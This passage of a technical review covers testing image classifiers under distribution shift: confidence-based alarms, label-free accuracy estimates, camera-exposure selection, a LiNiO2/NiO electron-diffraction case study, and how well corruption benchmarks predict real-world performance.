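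With batches of 1,000 images and a 1% false-alarm rate, this test detected all ten animals when Sun and Lampert showed them to the networks one kind at a time. It also detected a feed that had frozen on a single picture. A simpler test, which checked only for a drop in mean confidence, missed four of the ten animals, including the bobcat, for which the networks' confidence was higher than on familiar images.

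The alarm responds to changes in confidence, not accuracy. If a shop began to sell only products that are easy to recognise, confidences would rise and trigger the alarm although nothing was wrong. Accuracy can also fall with little change in confidence, which is more dangerous. In the satellite-trained models, confidence hardly depended on how far cloud, noise or blur had moved an image's internal representation, so the alarm could trigger late or not at all.

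### Estimating accuracy without labels

The simplest estimate of accuracy is mean confidence, which is correct if the classifier is well calibrated on the new images. In the three-bin example, it would give 92% instead of the true 70%.

Another simple method estimates accuracy as the share of images on which the classifier's confidence is above a threshold. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021), in *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*, tested this with a threshold of 0.9. For a new set of photographs resembling CIFAR-10, the estimate was 87% and the true accuracy was 88%. For a network trained on MNIST and tested on handwritten digits from another collection, the estimate was 30% and the true accuracy was 66%. A different threshold would have worked better there, but choosing it requires labels.

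Deng and colleagues proposed using a side task that provides its own labels. They trained networks to do two things at once: classify the image and tell whether someone had turned it by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. On new images, software makes the turns itself, so it knows the right answers. They measured accuracy on both tasks for 500 altered versions of CIFAR-10 and found a correlation of 0.977. For photographs from the COCO collection it was 0.883. A straight line fitted to such results converts rotation accuracy into an estimate of classification accuracy:

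classification accuracy ≈ w₁ × rotation accuracy + w₀

These estimates were typically off by 2.7 points on three unfamiliar photograph collections. For the second digit collection, the estimate was 53%, well below the true 66% but much closer than the threshold count.

The method relies on a shift harming both tasks in a fixed proportion. It fails for balls and other objects with no clear upright position. It would also fail with a camera mounted on its side, because it depends on each picture arriving upright. The biggest obstacle for a frozen classifier is that Deng and colleagues trained both tasks together, so the owner of an ordinary classifier can't add the second task without changing the weights.

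### A score that responds to harmful shifts

An alarm that sounds for every change in the images wastes people's time, because many changes are harmless. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, designed a score that is meant to respond only to changes that matter to a particular classifier. For an image x, it is

score(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x)

Here f is the classifier's confidence in its chosen class, and ∇f shows which pixel changes would affect that confidence most. Δf is the sum of the second derivatives of f. The density p describes how common different images were in training, and ∇log p, which a separate generative model estimates, points towards more typical images. If that model had no errors, the average score would be zero for images like the training images. The method partly corrects for these errors by subtracting the average score on training data.

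A small example shows how the average score does not change under harmless shifts. Suppose each input is two independent normal variables, x₁ and x₂, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the task is to calculate x₂ − x₁. Then ∇log p is (−x₁, −x₂), ∇f is (−1, 1) and Δf is 0, so the score is x₁ − x₂. Adding the same amount to both numbers does not change the right answer, and the average score stays at zero. Raising x₁ and lowering x₂ by equal amounts changes the answer as much as any shift of the same length can. If that length is 10, the average score rises to 14.1.

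Kozyra and Reinert trained a small network on this task and found that the score rose and fell with its errors, while a measure of how unusual the inputs were stayed nearly the same in every direction. They then tested a convolutional network on MNIST digits with wide black borders, so that moving a digit didn't push any of it out of the frame. Moving the digits barely changed accuracy or the score, but rotating them lowered accuracy and raised the score.

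The score depends on a good model of the training images, and no simple test shows whether a model is good enough. The score also requires the classifier's gradients, which a factory with a sealed inspection camera does not have. On ImageNet, a version that used only the predicted class was worse than plain confidence at telling familiar images from those in unfamiliar collections (average AUC 0.68 versus 0.87), possibly because it missed changes in the other 999 classes. Combining the strongest responses from many classes raised the average AUC to 0.85.

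### Realignment and orientation search

A system can also correct an image before the classifier receives it. If a tilt sensor or a printed mark gives the camera's angle, software can rotate each image back. For a classifier that tolerates rotations of up to 15 degrees, a correction that is off by 5 degrees should do little harm, although resampling still blurs the image. Estimating the angle from the image itself is riskier, as Woehrer's tests with re-saved JPEG files showed.

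Orientation search needs no measured angle. The software tries several rotations of the image and keeps the one that gives the highest confidence. *Rotation-Robust Regression with Convolutional Model Trees* tested this on MNIST with five candidates between −40 and 40 degrees. The classifiers were small groups of decision trees with linear models inside, not neural networks, and their parameters stayed fixed during the search. One of them gave these results:

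| Rotation of the test image (degrees) | −60 | −40 | −20 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without search | 18% | 38% | 75% | 92% | 77% | 37% | 18% |
| Accuracy with search | 43% | 58% | 60% | 60% | 59% | 56% | 40% |

The search raised accuracy at large angles but lowered it sharply near upright, where it often replaced a good orientation with a bad one. Averaged over the seven angles, accuracy rose from 51% to 54%, but these angles are rarely equally common in practice. If 90% of the digits were upright and the rest were turned by 60 degrees, the search would lower accuracy from 85% to 58%. A sensible change would be to keep the original orientation unless another gave much higher confidence. The results come from a single training run, so small differences between angles mean little.

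### Choosing the camera settings

Software cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes Lens, a system that controls the camera instead. Lens photographs the same scene with different settings for sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture, then keeps the shot that gives the classifier the highest confidence.

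They tested it on two sets of real photographs, each with 27 combinations of settings. ImageNet-ES contains photographs of pictures displayed on a screen. ImageNet-ES Diverse contains photographs of subjects that give off no light, taken under more varied lighting. The table gives average accuracy over 12 models. The last column gives the best accuracy that any choice among the settings could achieve. Finding that choice requires knowing the labels.

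| Test set | Automatic exposure | Random setting | Lens | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-ES | 59.8% | 65.6% | 85.6% | 95.4% |
| ImageNet-ES Diverse | 34.2% | 21.4% | 59.8% | 77.3% |

Automatic exposure was a weak baseline on ImageNet-ES, since even a random setting did better. Lens beat a random setting by 20 points on ImageNet-ES and by 38 points on the other set. Some of the shots Lens selected looked too dark or too bright to people. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet-ES, Lens raised accuracy from 39.2% to 73.8%, whereas re-estimating the normalisation averages lowered it to 34.2%.

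Capturing all 27 shots takes 2.4 seconds, so the subject must keep still. Using six random settings cut the time to 0.5 seconds, but EfficientNet-B0's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 76.2% on ImageNet-ES and from 39.6% to 32.4% on the harder set.

Lens and orientation search both rely on confidence, but confidence worked much better for choosing exposure than for choosing angle. This may be because a bad exposure removes evidence for every class, while rotating a digit can make it look convincingly like another.

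Im, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measurement Plasticity* that confidence can still favour a bad exposure, because a poor shot can produce a confident wrong answer. Their system chooses several shots whose internal representations are closest to those of ordinary training photographs, then takes a vote among the predictions. With a frozen CLIP model, it scored 87.9% on ImageNet-ES and 67.3% on ImageNet-ES Diverse, compared with 84.9% and 65.2% for the best combinations of Lens with other methods. Artificially varying the brightness and colour of automatically exposed photographs gave little or no benefit, which fits the idea that those shots had already lost information.

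When any of these corrections is used, the tolerance limit applies to the classifier and the correction together, as it does when dead pixels are filled in. The tester should therefore rerun the whole sweep, including zero severity, with the correction switched on.

### From a tolerance limit to a written limit of use

A tolerance limit helps other people only if it becomes a condition that they can check. In the earlier rotation example, the tolerance limit was 15 degrees. If an installer can measure the camera's angle only to within 2 degrees, the written limit should be 13 degrees. It might read:

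> The camera should be within 13 degrees of upright, and its angle should be checked every month. In tests on 1,000 images that we rotated in software, accuracy was 90% (±1.8 points) at 15 degrees and fell below 85% at 20 degrees. We used clean, well-lit images of bolts, nuts and washers, so the limit does not cover dim light or a dirty lens. If the hourly confidence test raises an alarm, all images should go to an inspector. Automatic sorting should resume only after 300 newly labelled images show that accuracy is above 85%.

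The limit has to hold for every class that matters. In the X-ray example, the classifier passed at 89% overall, but a written limit would have to either exclude tuberculosis or cap noise at a lower level, where the classifier still detects it. Separate limits for angle and noise do not cover a tilted camera in dim light unless the tester has tried that combination.

Severity is sometimes hard to measure once the classifier is in use. A hospital worker, for example, cannot easily measure the noise level of a finished scan but can check the scanner's settings. The written limit should therefore name the relevant setting and the values tested.

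The tester can use the altered images to decide how far to rely on the confidence test's alarm. Suppose the test starts to detect rotation at 25 degrees, but the tolerance limit is 15. Between those angles, the classifier can fall below its accuracy threshold without warning, so the monthly angle check is essential. If the alarm instead sounded at 12 degrees, it could catch a slipping camera between checks.

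## An electron-diffraction classifier tested on simulated and real images

Lithium nickel oxide (LiNiO2) is a cathode material for lithium-ion batteries. Parts of it can turn into nickel oxide (NiO), which reduces the battery's capacity, so researchers need to map where this happens. In *LiNiO2/NiO Phase Prediction Using Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), Scheunert, Ahmed and colleagues trained networks to tell the two materials apart in diffraction patterns from an electron microscope. They trained only on simulated patterns, then tested the networks on more severely altered simulations and on real measurements. A convolutional network scored 98% on patterns with unfamiliar distortions, but correctly labelled only 60% of a small set of real NiO patterns.

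### Diffraction patterns and why the two crystals can look alike

The microscope sends a narrow beam of electrons through a thin slice of material onto a camera. The regular planes of atoms in a crystal deflect many of the electrons in a few directions, so the camera records a diffraction pattern with a bright central spot from the undeflected beam and fainter spots around it. Amorphous material has no regular planes and produces diffuse rings, while vacuum leaves only the central spot. The microscope records one pattern at each point of a grid, so a scan of 200 by 200 points produces 40,000 images.

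The pattern changes when the crystal turns. Ophus, Zeltmann and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Crystal Orientation Mapping in py4DSTEM using Sparse Correlation Matching*, describe the geometry. Each possible spot corresponds to a point in an abstract three-dimensional lattice, and the spot appears only if its point lies close to an imaginary surface called the Ewald sphere. Turning the crystal turns the lattice and brings different points near the sphere. For a slice of thickness t, the amplitude of a spot depends on the distance s between its point and the sphere:

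sin(πst) / (πs)

A spot's intensity first reaches zero when its reciprocal-lattice point is a distance s = 1/t from the Ewald sphere, where t is the slice's thickness, so a thinner slice can show spots whose points are farther from the sphere. The pattern therefore depends on thickness as well as orientation.

NiO has the same structure as table salt, with nickel and oxygen in place of sodium and chlorine. LiNiO2 is similar, except that lithium and nickel occupy alternate layers of metal atoms, as Phillips, Steele and colleagues (2025) explain in *Collinear Jahn−Teller Ordering Induces Monoclinic Distortion in "Defect-Free" LiNiO2*. An electron beam perpendicular to these layers passes through almost the same arrangement of atoms in both crystals. Crystallographers label this direction [0001] in LiNiO2 and [111] in NiO. When Scheunert and colleagues gave a simulated [0001] pattern of LiNiO2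 to a network trained only on NiO, it identified the orientation as [111].

### What the training images contained

Scheunert and colleagues simulated 152,120 orientations of LiNiO2 and 38,918 of NiO, each at four thicknesses from 10 to 70 nanometres. They made four times as many altered copies of each NiO orientation, so that the two materials would have similar numbers of images. With 450,000 images each for amorphous material and vacuum, the training set contained about 3.7 million patterns. The alterations were:

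- random noise
- a smooth hump of extra intensity to imitate diffusely scattered electrons, and overlapping waves to imitate amorphous material on the surface, with random shapes and strengths, in half of the images
- random cropping, to imitate different magnifications and off-centre patterns
- clipping of the brightest values at a random level, to imitate different cameras
- smoothing with a Gaussian filter.

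The smoothing came last, so it also blurred the noise. This is realistic for shot noise but not for read noise, because the camera's light-emitting screen spreads each electron's signal over several pixels. Scheunert and colleagues suggest Poisson noise as a future improvement.

The study compared five networks: a convolutional network, a plain vision transformer, a Swin transformer (which compares nearby patches first and gradually merges them) and two convolution-transformer hybrids. On 1,000 training images per class, the convolutional network and the Swin transformer scored above 97%, while the plain transformer recognised only about 80% of the crystal patterns. Because these scores come from training images, they don't measure how well the networks handle new ones.

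### Results on simulated patterns outside the training range

One test cropped and shifted LiNiO2 patterns far more than in training. The convolutional network labelled every orientation correctly. The Swin transformer and the hybrid shown alongside it made errors near [0001], and under very strong cropping these errors spread suddenly to many other orientations. Scheunert and colleagues suggest that the transformers depended on relationships between distant spots, which cropping removes.

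The older method compares each pattern with a library of simulated ones. A shift of just 5 pixels, or a slightly wrong magnification, caused it to misclassify some LiNiO2 orientations as NiO. The networks' tolerance of misalignment is therefore a practical advantage.

However, the perfect score covers only LiNiO2 patterns, so a network that labelled every crystal LiNiO2 would also get 100%. The convolutional network did recognise ordinary simulated NiO, but extreme cropping could still bias its answers towards LiNiO2, and only the same test on NiO can rule this out.

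Another test used orientations missing from the training set, in small steps around directions where the two materials are hard to distinguish. The convolutional network and the Swin transformer labelled almost all of them correctly, even when the spots had low contrast, but the plain transformer mislabelled most. Every test orientation was close to one in the training set, so this shows that the two successful networks could classify orientations slightly different from those they were trained on.

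The hardest distortions were a strong shear, which moves the spots relative to one another, and thin lines of random length, direction and brightness. Neither was in the training images. The convolutional network and the Swin transformer both scored 98%.

The lines imitated Kikuchi lines, which appear when electrons scatter diffusely inside a thick crystal and its planes then deflect them. Real Kikuchi lines form pairs whose positions depend on the crystal's orientation. Random lines test whether a network tolerates clutter, but they do not reproduce the link between real Kikuchi lines and the diffraction spots.

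### Results on real samples

On a nearly pure LiNiO2 sample, all five networks labelled the crystal almost entirely as LiNiO2. The convolutional network made almost no false NiO predictions, but the transformers labelled some of the sample's edges as NiO.

Scheunert and colleagues then tested a sample that they had heated for six more hours, which creates NiO at its outer edge. All five networks detected a thin layer of NiO there, but its exact position and thickness varied between networks. The correct answer was also unclear, because separate measurements showed that much of the edge was in transition between LiNiO2 and NiO, and the networks could only label each region as pure LiNiO2 or pure NiO.

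Scheunert and colleagues also trained two further networks, each to find the orientation of one material, and chose the material whose network was more confident. This method chose the wrong material for about 12% of the simulated crystal patterns. On the real LiNiO2 sample, it labelled many whole grains and all the grain boundaries as NiO, even though they had used temperature scaling to better calibrate both networks' confidence. At a grain boundary, the beam can pass through two overlapping crystals, and the training images included no such overlaps.

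In all the real datasets, the networks confused vacuum with amorphous material. The likely cause is afterglow, in which the camera's screen keeps glowing faintly after the beam moves from the sample into empty space. Imperfect correction for uneven camera sensitivity probably contributes. The preprocessing takes the logarithm of the image, which amplifies the glow. With log(1 + intensity), a background of 10 units beside a peak of 100,000 rises from 0.01% of the peak to about 21%.

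Raising the background slightly helped the networks to separate vacuum from amorphous material but made them worse at separating LiNiO2 from NiO, so Scheunert and colleagues left the images uncorrected. The two non-crystal classes addressed an earlier problem reported in *Determining the grain orientations of battery materials from electron diffraction patterns* (Scheunert, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), where a network assigned crystal orientations to an amorphous region with very high confidence because it had no other class to assign.

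The real NiO test used a handful of patterns from three recordings, chosen to avoid overlapping crystals.

| Network | Simulated training images | Real NiO patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Over 97% | 60% |
| Swin transformer | Over 97% | 80% |
| Hybrid that also receives the original image | 94% | 100% |
| Plain transformer | About 80% on the two crystals | 100% |

The other hybrid scored 80% on the real patterns. Scheunert and colleagues attribute the plain transformer's perfect score to bias, because it performed so poorly in simulation. The transformer also mislabelled one whole grain of the heated sample as NiO, which fits that explanation. But it labelled most of the pure LiNiO2 sample correctly, so it does not label every real crystal as NiO.

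The small sample makes this ranking unreliable. All the scores are multiples of 20%, which would fit a set of 5 or 10 patterns. With 5 patterns, the 95% Wilson interval is 23% to 88% for a score of 60%, and 57% to 100% for a perfect score. Even with 10 patterns, the difference between the convolutional network and the plain transformer would not be significant in a paired comparison (p = 0.125).

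The test is more informative about the convolutional network's 98% accuracy in simulation. If the network were also right 98% of the time on real NiO, the chance of two or more errors in 5 patterns would be only about 0.4%. This assumes the patterns are independent, which may not be true. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *A benchmark dataset and baseline methods for four-dimensional STEM diffraction patterns* that neighbouring scan points share the same crystal structure and detector conditions. A sample with thousands of scan points can therefore contain only a few independent orientations.

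### Heat maps that point to a few faint spots

To see what the convolutional network used, Scheunert and colleagues made heat maps with a method called Grad-CAM. For each filter f in a convolutional layer, the method takes the grid of responses A_f and calculates

heat map = Σ_f α_f A_f

where α_f is the average, over all positions, of how much a small change in that filter's response would change the class score. The map keeps only the positive values.

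In a simulated [0001] pattern of LiNiO2, the evidence for "LiNiO2" was concentrated in one small area without bright spots. When the pattern shifted, this area moved with it. Once the area reached the edge of the image, the evidence moved to a single diffraction spot elsewhere. Evidence for "NiO" was spread across much of the pattern and was strongest near the centre, where seven bright spots are in the same positions for both materials.

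An overlay of the two patterns revealed a faint spot in the highlighted area that appears in both materials but is brighter in LiNiO2. The network may therefore have relied on a few faint spots to separate the most similar orientations. The background in real patterns could hide such spots. Guan and colleagues compared 522 real patterns with 520 simulated ones and found that the simulated patterns had less diffuse intensity away from the centre. Their simulations had no added background, so the difference may be smaller for the training images of Scheunert and colleagues.

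The heat maps are suggestive, but Draelos and Carin (2020) showed in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that Grad-CAM can highlight places the network did not use, because it averages each filter's effect over all positions. The convolutional network here has later layers with separate weights for each position, so its heat maps could have this problem.

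A tester can check a heat map by removing the highlighted area and measuring how much the confidence falls, but the result depends on how the area is removed. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) removed parts of breast MRI scans in the order Grad-CAM ranked them. When they covered the parts with black patches, the average confidence during removal was 0.347, hardly lower than 0.355 for a random order. When they made the network ignore the parts instead, the average was 0.336 for the Grad-CAM order and 0.512 for a random order.

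For the diffraction network, a tester could replace the faint spot with the surrounding background, then do the same to an equally large area elsewhere. If confidence in LiNiO2 fell only when the spot was replaced, that would mean the network depends on the spot. Scheunert and colleagues suggest hiding such spots during training so that the network has to use more of the pattern.

### Changing one simulation setting and retraining

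The heat maps also showed a ring that contributed little to a "NiO" answer. The ring matched a gap in the simulated NiO pattern, and the faint LiNiO2 spot fell inside it. The gap came from a simulation setting that saves computation by leaving out every spot whose lattice point is too far from the Ewald sphere. Leaving out some spots also changes the brightness of others, because electrons can scatter more than once.

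Scheunert and colleagues made new training images with a range of values for this threshold and retrained every network. The results changed in both directions:

- All five retrained networks labelled every real NiO pattern correctly, including the convolutional network, which had scored 60%.
- The convolutional network now mistook simulated LiNiO2 patterns near [0001] for NiO.
- On the heated sample, predictions inside the LiNiO2 grains became very noisy, and the convolutional network labelled one entire grain as NiO.
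- Only the convolutional network still found the NiO layer at the sample's edge.

Part of the improvement may be a shift in bias toward NiO, since more NiO answers would raise the score on a set that contains only NiO and lower it on LiNiO2. The loss of the edge layer in the other networks does not fit this explanation, which suggests that retraining changed more than how often they chose one material overall.

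The original shear and crop tests could not reveal this sensitivity because they altered the pattern after the simulation had left out the spots. A tester could measure it by simulating new patterns with different thresholds and running the original networks on them without retraining.

### Which conclusions the simulated tests supported

The simulated tests support the narrow conclusion that the convolutional network can recognise LiNiO2 in badly cropped or off-centre patterns that otherwise resemble its training images. The network also mapped the real LiNiO2 sample cleanly, which is consistent with this conclusion, but the data from that sample covered few orientations and included no such extreme misalignment. The simulated tests also correctly indicated that the network was a good choice for mapping LiNiO2.

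The tests on simulated images did not support using 98% as an estimate of accuracy in the microscope. They did not reveal the confusion between vacuum and amorphous material because the simulations contained no afterglow. There are also too few real patterns to determine which network is best for real NiO, and the simulated tests cannot determine this either.

Some of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. A tester could crop, shift and shear the real LiNiO2 patterns in graded steps, which would keep the real background and show how accuracy changes as each alteration increases. They could also test the effect of afterglow directly, using frames recorded just after the beam leaves the sample. Testing on real NiO would take more work, because at 90% accuracy, a margin of error of 5 percentage points requires about 140 independent patterns, preferably from many different crystals and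 recordings.

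## Whether results on altered images predict results on real ones

In the diffraction study, a network that scored 98% on distorted simulations labelled only 60% of a few real nickel oxide patterns correctly. Whether a test on altered images is a good guide to real ones depends on which of three claims the tester wants to make:

- Accuracy: this classifier will be right 85% of the time on real images taken in dim light.
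- Ranking: classifier A will do better than classifier B in dim light.
- Weakness: dim light is one of the conditions that make this classifier fail.

The accuracy claim is the hardest to support because the predicted accuracy has to be close to the real one. A ranking can be correct even if every score is 20 points too high, and a weakness can be real even if its measured size is wrong. Most studies have tested rankings, because researchers can download many models and compare their scores on altered and real images.

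### Effective robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) was the largest early comparison of results on altered and real images. It tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The altered images included adversarial attacks and 38 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and artificial fog. The real images came from seven unmodified sets, including ImageNetV2, which other researchers had collected by repeating the procedure behind the original ImageNet test set, and ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual viewpoints and against varied backgrounds.

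Raw accuracy on shifted images, like the ImageNet-C score, reflects both a model's robustness and its general quality. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% on standard images to 75% on shifted ones, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores one point higher on the shifted images, even though it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5.

To separate the two qualities, they fitted a curve β to models trained without any special robustness method. The curve predicts accuracy on shifted images from accuracy on standard ones. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats this prediction:

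ρ = (accuracy on shifted images) − β(accuracy on standard images)

Suppose the curve predicts 68% for a model with 80% standard accuracy and 79% for one with 90%. The first model then has an effective robustness of 75 − 68 = 7 points, and the second has 76 − 79 = −3 points.

High effective robustness is not enough to recommend a model. Training against adversarial attacks gave an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames. But the ResNet-50 networks trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the ordinary ResNet-50, because they had lost so much accuracy overall.

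Effective robustness to corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24), and effective robustness to adversarial attacks showed almost no correlation with it (−0.05). No single corruption was a consistent predictor across the datasets of real images. Brightness and Gaussian blur came closer than most, but training on them did not produce substantial effective robustness on new photographs. Training on much more data was the main approach that helped, but the benefit was small and uneven. In the best case it reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, while one network trained on 300 million images showed no gain.

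Standard accuracy, by contrast, predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly among the ordinary models. Someone choosing one of those models to classify new photographs of the same general kind could have skipped the corruption test.

These results are less informative about a known camera problem. ImageNetV2 was not built by tilting a camera or raising its noise, so there was no particular reason to expect robustness to noise to help. A factory with a noisy sensor needs to know whether results on artificial noise predict results on real noise, and this comparison did not pair alterations with their real counterparts.

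### Selecting alterations that predict real shifts

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, replied that the choice of alterations matters. They measured the overlap between each pair of 40 alterations, meaning how much training on one made a network more robust to the other. They then sorted the alterations into six groups, five of which had a recognisable theme: spatial changes, blur, lighting, fine grain and colour.

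They drew thousands of random sets of alterations from these groups. For each set, they measured the accuracy drops of 21 models and correlated them with the same models' drops on five real image sets. Six alterations from only two groups gave an average correlation of 0.67, while six that covered all the groups gave 0.72. Three alterations from every group gave 0.75, compared with 0.70 for ImageNet-C.

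The advantage over ImageNet-C is small. With 21 models, a single correlation of 0.75 has a 95% interval from about 0.47 to 0.89. The advantage also reversed on ImageNetV2, where ImageNet-C had a correlation of 0.86 and the balanced selections averaged 0.79.

That 0.86 is far above the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found for a similar comparison, but the two studies used different models and measures. Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, which does not remove the effect of a model's general quality. They checked that their models had comparable accuracy on clean images, but the set ranged from the small ResNet-18 to a very large ResNeXt-101, so some of that effect probably remained. Their advice to cover several kinds of alteration is still sensible, because it takes little extra work.

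### Models that have already seen the corruptions

Many newer classifiers learn from hundreds of millions of images collected from the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that these collections include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. The training data therefore covers most ImageNet-C corruptions, and a high score may show only that a model was trained on similar images.

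One study tested 58 models on six new distortions stranger than those in ImageNet-C, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. Scores levelled off on ImageNet-C but varied widely on the new distortions. One large transformer correctly classified 99.8% of undistorted images into 16 broad classes, but only 45% of mosaics and 25% of images with stickers. Training on the distortions raised these scores to 81% and 67%, so the distorted images still contained enough information for much better results.

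If a classifier learned to handle blur from web photographs, that helps an owner whose camera produces similar blur. Familiarity with the distortions becomes a problem when someone takes a high ImageNet-C score as evidence that the classifier will cope with changes it has never seen. The new distortions test that better, but few cameras produce mosaics, and Li and colleagues did not check whether their ranking predicts performance under real shifts.

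Model rankings on ImageNet-C can also differ from rankings on real shifts. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compares vision transformers trained in different ways, and their order on ImageNet-C differed from their order on natural shifts. Two of the training methods had only one run each in that comparison, so the difference could be due to chance.

Dünkel and colleagues found that the ranking of classifiers also changed with severity when they only reduced contrast, so an average over all severities may give the wrong order for a particular camera. They also retrained a ResNet-50 partly on generated images, and it became more accurate on a set of real shifted images, which is some evidence that generated changes can resemble real ones.

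### Artificial and real weather in street scenes

Weather allows a closer comparison, because researchers can pair artificial snow with real snow. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) did this for models that segment street scenes into roads, cars, people and so on. They tested the models on images altered with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the middle severity, then on real street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

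The last column of the table converts each correlation r into the chance that two randomly chosen models rank in the same order on both kinds of image. The formula, 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, assumes that the scores are jointly normal. Guessing the order would be right 50% of the time.

| Altered images | Real images | Correlation across models | Chance of the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All conditions | 0.76 | 77% |
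| Snow | Snow | 0.87 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 | 59% |

The average score over all corruptions predicts fairly well which model is better in bad conditions generally. Artificial fog is only slightly more reliable than guessing for predicting which model handles real fog better. The standard brightness corruption is a weak predictor of performance at night, as expected, because it makes images lighter.

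How realistic an alteration looked was a poor guide to how well it predicted results on real images. The artificial snow did not look much like real snow, yet it had the highest correlation. Artificial frost, which lays a semi-transparent picture of ice over the scene, predicted results in real fog better than artificial fog did. Adjusting artificial weather until its contrast and colour match real photographs, as Hasan and Peng did for crowd counting, therefore does not guarantee that rankings will hold on real images.

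Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable substitute for real ones when comparing models. That is reasonable for the average, but not for fog or night. Their result also does not contradict the 2020 study, because they correlated raw scores. A model that is better at street scenes in general will tend to score higher on both altered and real images, which alone could produce much of the 0.76 correlation.

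### Why a correlation does not give one model's accuracy

Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on artificial snow, and 30%, 35% and 40% on real snow. The correlation is 1 and the models rank in the same order on both, but their accuracy is 30 to 40 points lower on real snow. The correlation doesn't reflect this drop because adding a constant to all the real scores, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves it unchanged.

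A tester could convert synthetic scores into real ones by fitting a line to models that have both. If the real scores have a standard deviation of s across models, the typical error that remains is

s × √(1 − r²)

With s = 10 points, a correlation of 0.76 leaves an error of 6.5 points. A correlation of 0.27 leaves 9.6 points, which is hardly better than predicting the average for every model.

The correlation also depends on which models are compared. Including both very old and very new models widens the spread of scores, which tends to raise the correlation. The synthetic ranking is therefore probably less reliable than the published correlation suggests when a buyer is choosing between two good models with similar scores.

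### Camera tracking in rain, fog and evening light

The choice of alteration can decide which system looks best. In *Failure or Drift?*, Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026) tested three programs that work out a camera's path from its video. ORB-SLAM2 follows distinctive points from frame to frame using hand-written rules, while DPVO and DROID-SLAM use neural networks. The tests used video of one drive through a city, altered in 115 ways, so the true path was always the same.

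Some alterations, such as added noise or a change in brightness, treated each frame as a flat picture. Others used the depth of the scene, so that fog, for example, thickened with distance. DPVO had the smaller error in 30 of 43 comparisons with flat alterations. DROID-SLAM had the smaller error in all 33 comparisons with depth-aware alterations, and in 14 of 15 comparisons with alterations that combined two effects. A buyer who ran only the simpler flat tests would probably have chosen DPVO.

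Thomas and colleagues then compared the combined effects with recordings of real drives. The table shows which program had the smaller error and by how many metres.

| Artificial condition | Result | Real condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and contrast | DROID-SLAM by 18.0 | Rainy afternoon | DROID-SLAM by 16.4 |
| Fog and contrast | DROID-SLAM by 2.3 | Winter morning | DROID-SLAM by 5.2 |
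| Brightness and contrast | DROID-SLAM by 5.5 | Cloudy evening | DPVO by 10.9 |

The ranking held in two of the three conditions. This is weak evidence, since tossing a coin for each condition would get at least two right half the time. Each condition also had only one real drive, on a different route and with a different camera from the altered video, so the close agreement in rain does not show that altered video can predict the size of an error. The altered evening video lacked headlights, uneven lighting, automatic exposure and the camera's own noise.

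The tests were more informative about how each program fails. ORB-SLAM2 often lost track and returned no usable path. It produced one in only 37 of 63 attempts with flat alterations and 15 of 23 with depth-aware ones. The two neural programs always returned a path, but under depth-aware and combined effects it was frequently more than 100 metres off. A car can switch to a backup sensor when a program reports failure, but if the program drifts without warning, the car may continue to steer by a wrong position. A classifier that cannot abstain has the same problem as the neural programs, since it returns a class even when it is wrong.

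The comparison with real drives covers only the two neural programs, so it does not show whether ORB-SLAM2 loses track as often in real rain. The study says synthetic corruptions are useful for diagnosis but "not as calibrated forecasts of deployment error". It recommends testing first with flat alterations to search widely, then with depth-aware ones to reproduce the physical cause more closely, and finally with real recordings to check the conclusion.

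### Photographing known images with a real camera

A photograph of a labelled picture has real camera noise and a known class. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, used such photographs to make ImageNet-ES, one of the two collections behind the Lens results. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and took 202,000 photographs of them with various camera settings, with the ceiling lamps on or off.

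Its successor, ImageNet-ES Diverse, uses prints instead of a screen. Baek and colleagues took 192,000 photographs of 1,000 pictures under six lighting arrangements. The table shows accuracy with the camera's automatic exposure and average accuracy over 27 manual settings.

| Model | Original pictures | Screen, automatic | Screen, manual | Prints, automatic | Prints, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
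| ResNet-50 | 86.0% | 32.1% | 50.4% | 17.6% | 12.0% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.1% | 62.0% | 66.3% | 33.6% | 21.4% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9% | 79.0% | 77.6% | 45.5% | 29.3% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.8% | 62.8% | 35.3% |

ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B3 differ in accuracy by only 2 points on the original pictures, but by 30 points on photographs of a screen taken with automatic exposure. Accuracy on clean images predicted results on ImageNetV2 well, but it is a much poorer predictor here.

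Photographing a screen reduces accuracy only a little by itself. In the first study, ResNet-50 scored 80.1% with the best manual camera settings, about 6 points below its score on the original images. Most of the loss under automatic exposure therefore came from the exposure.

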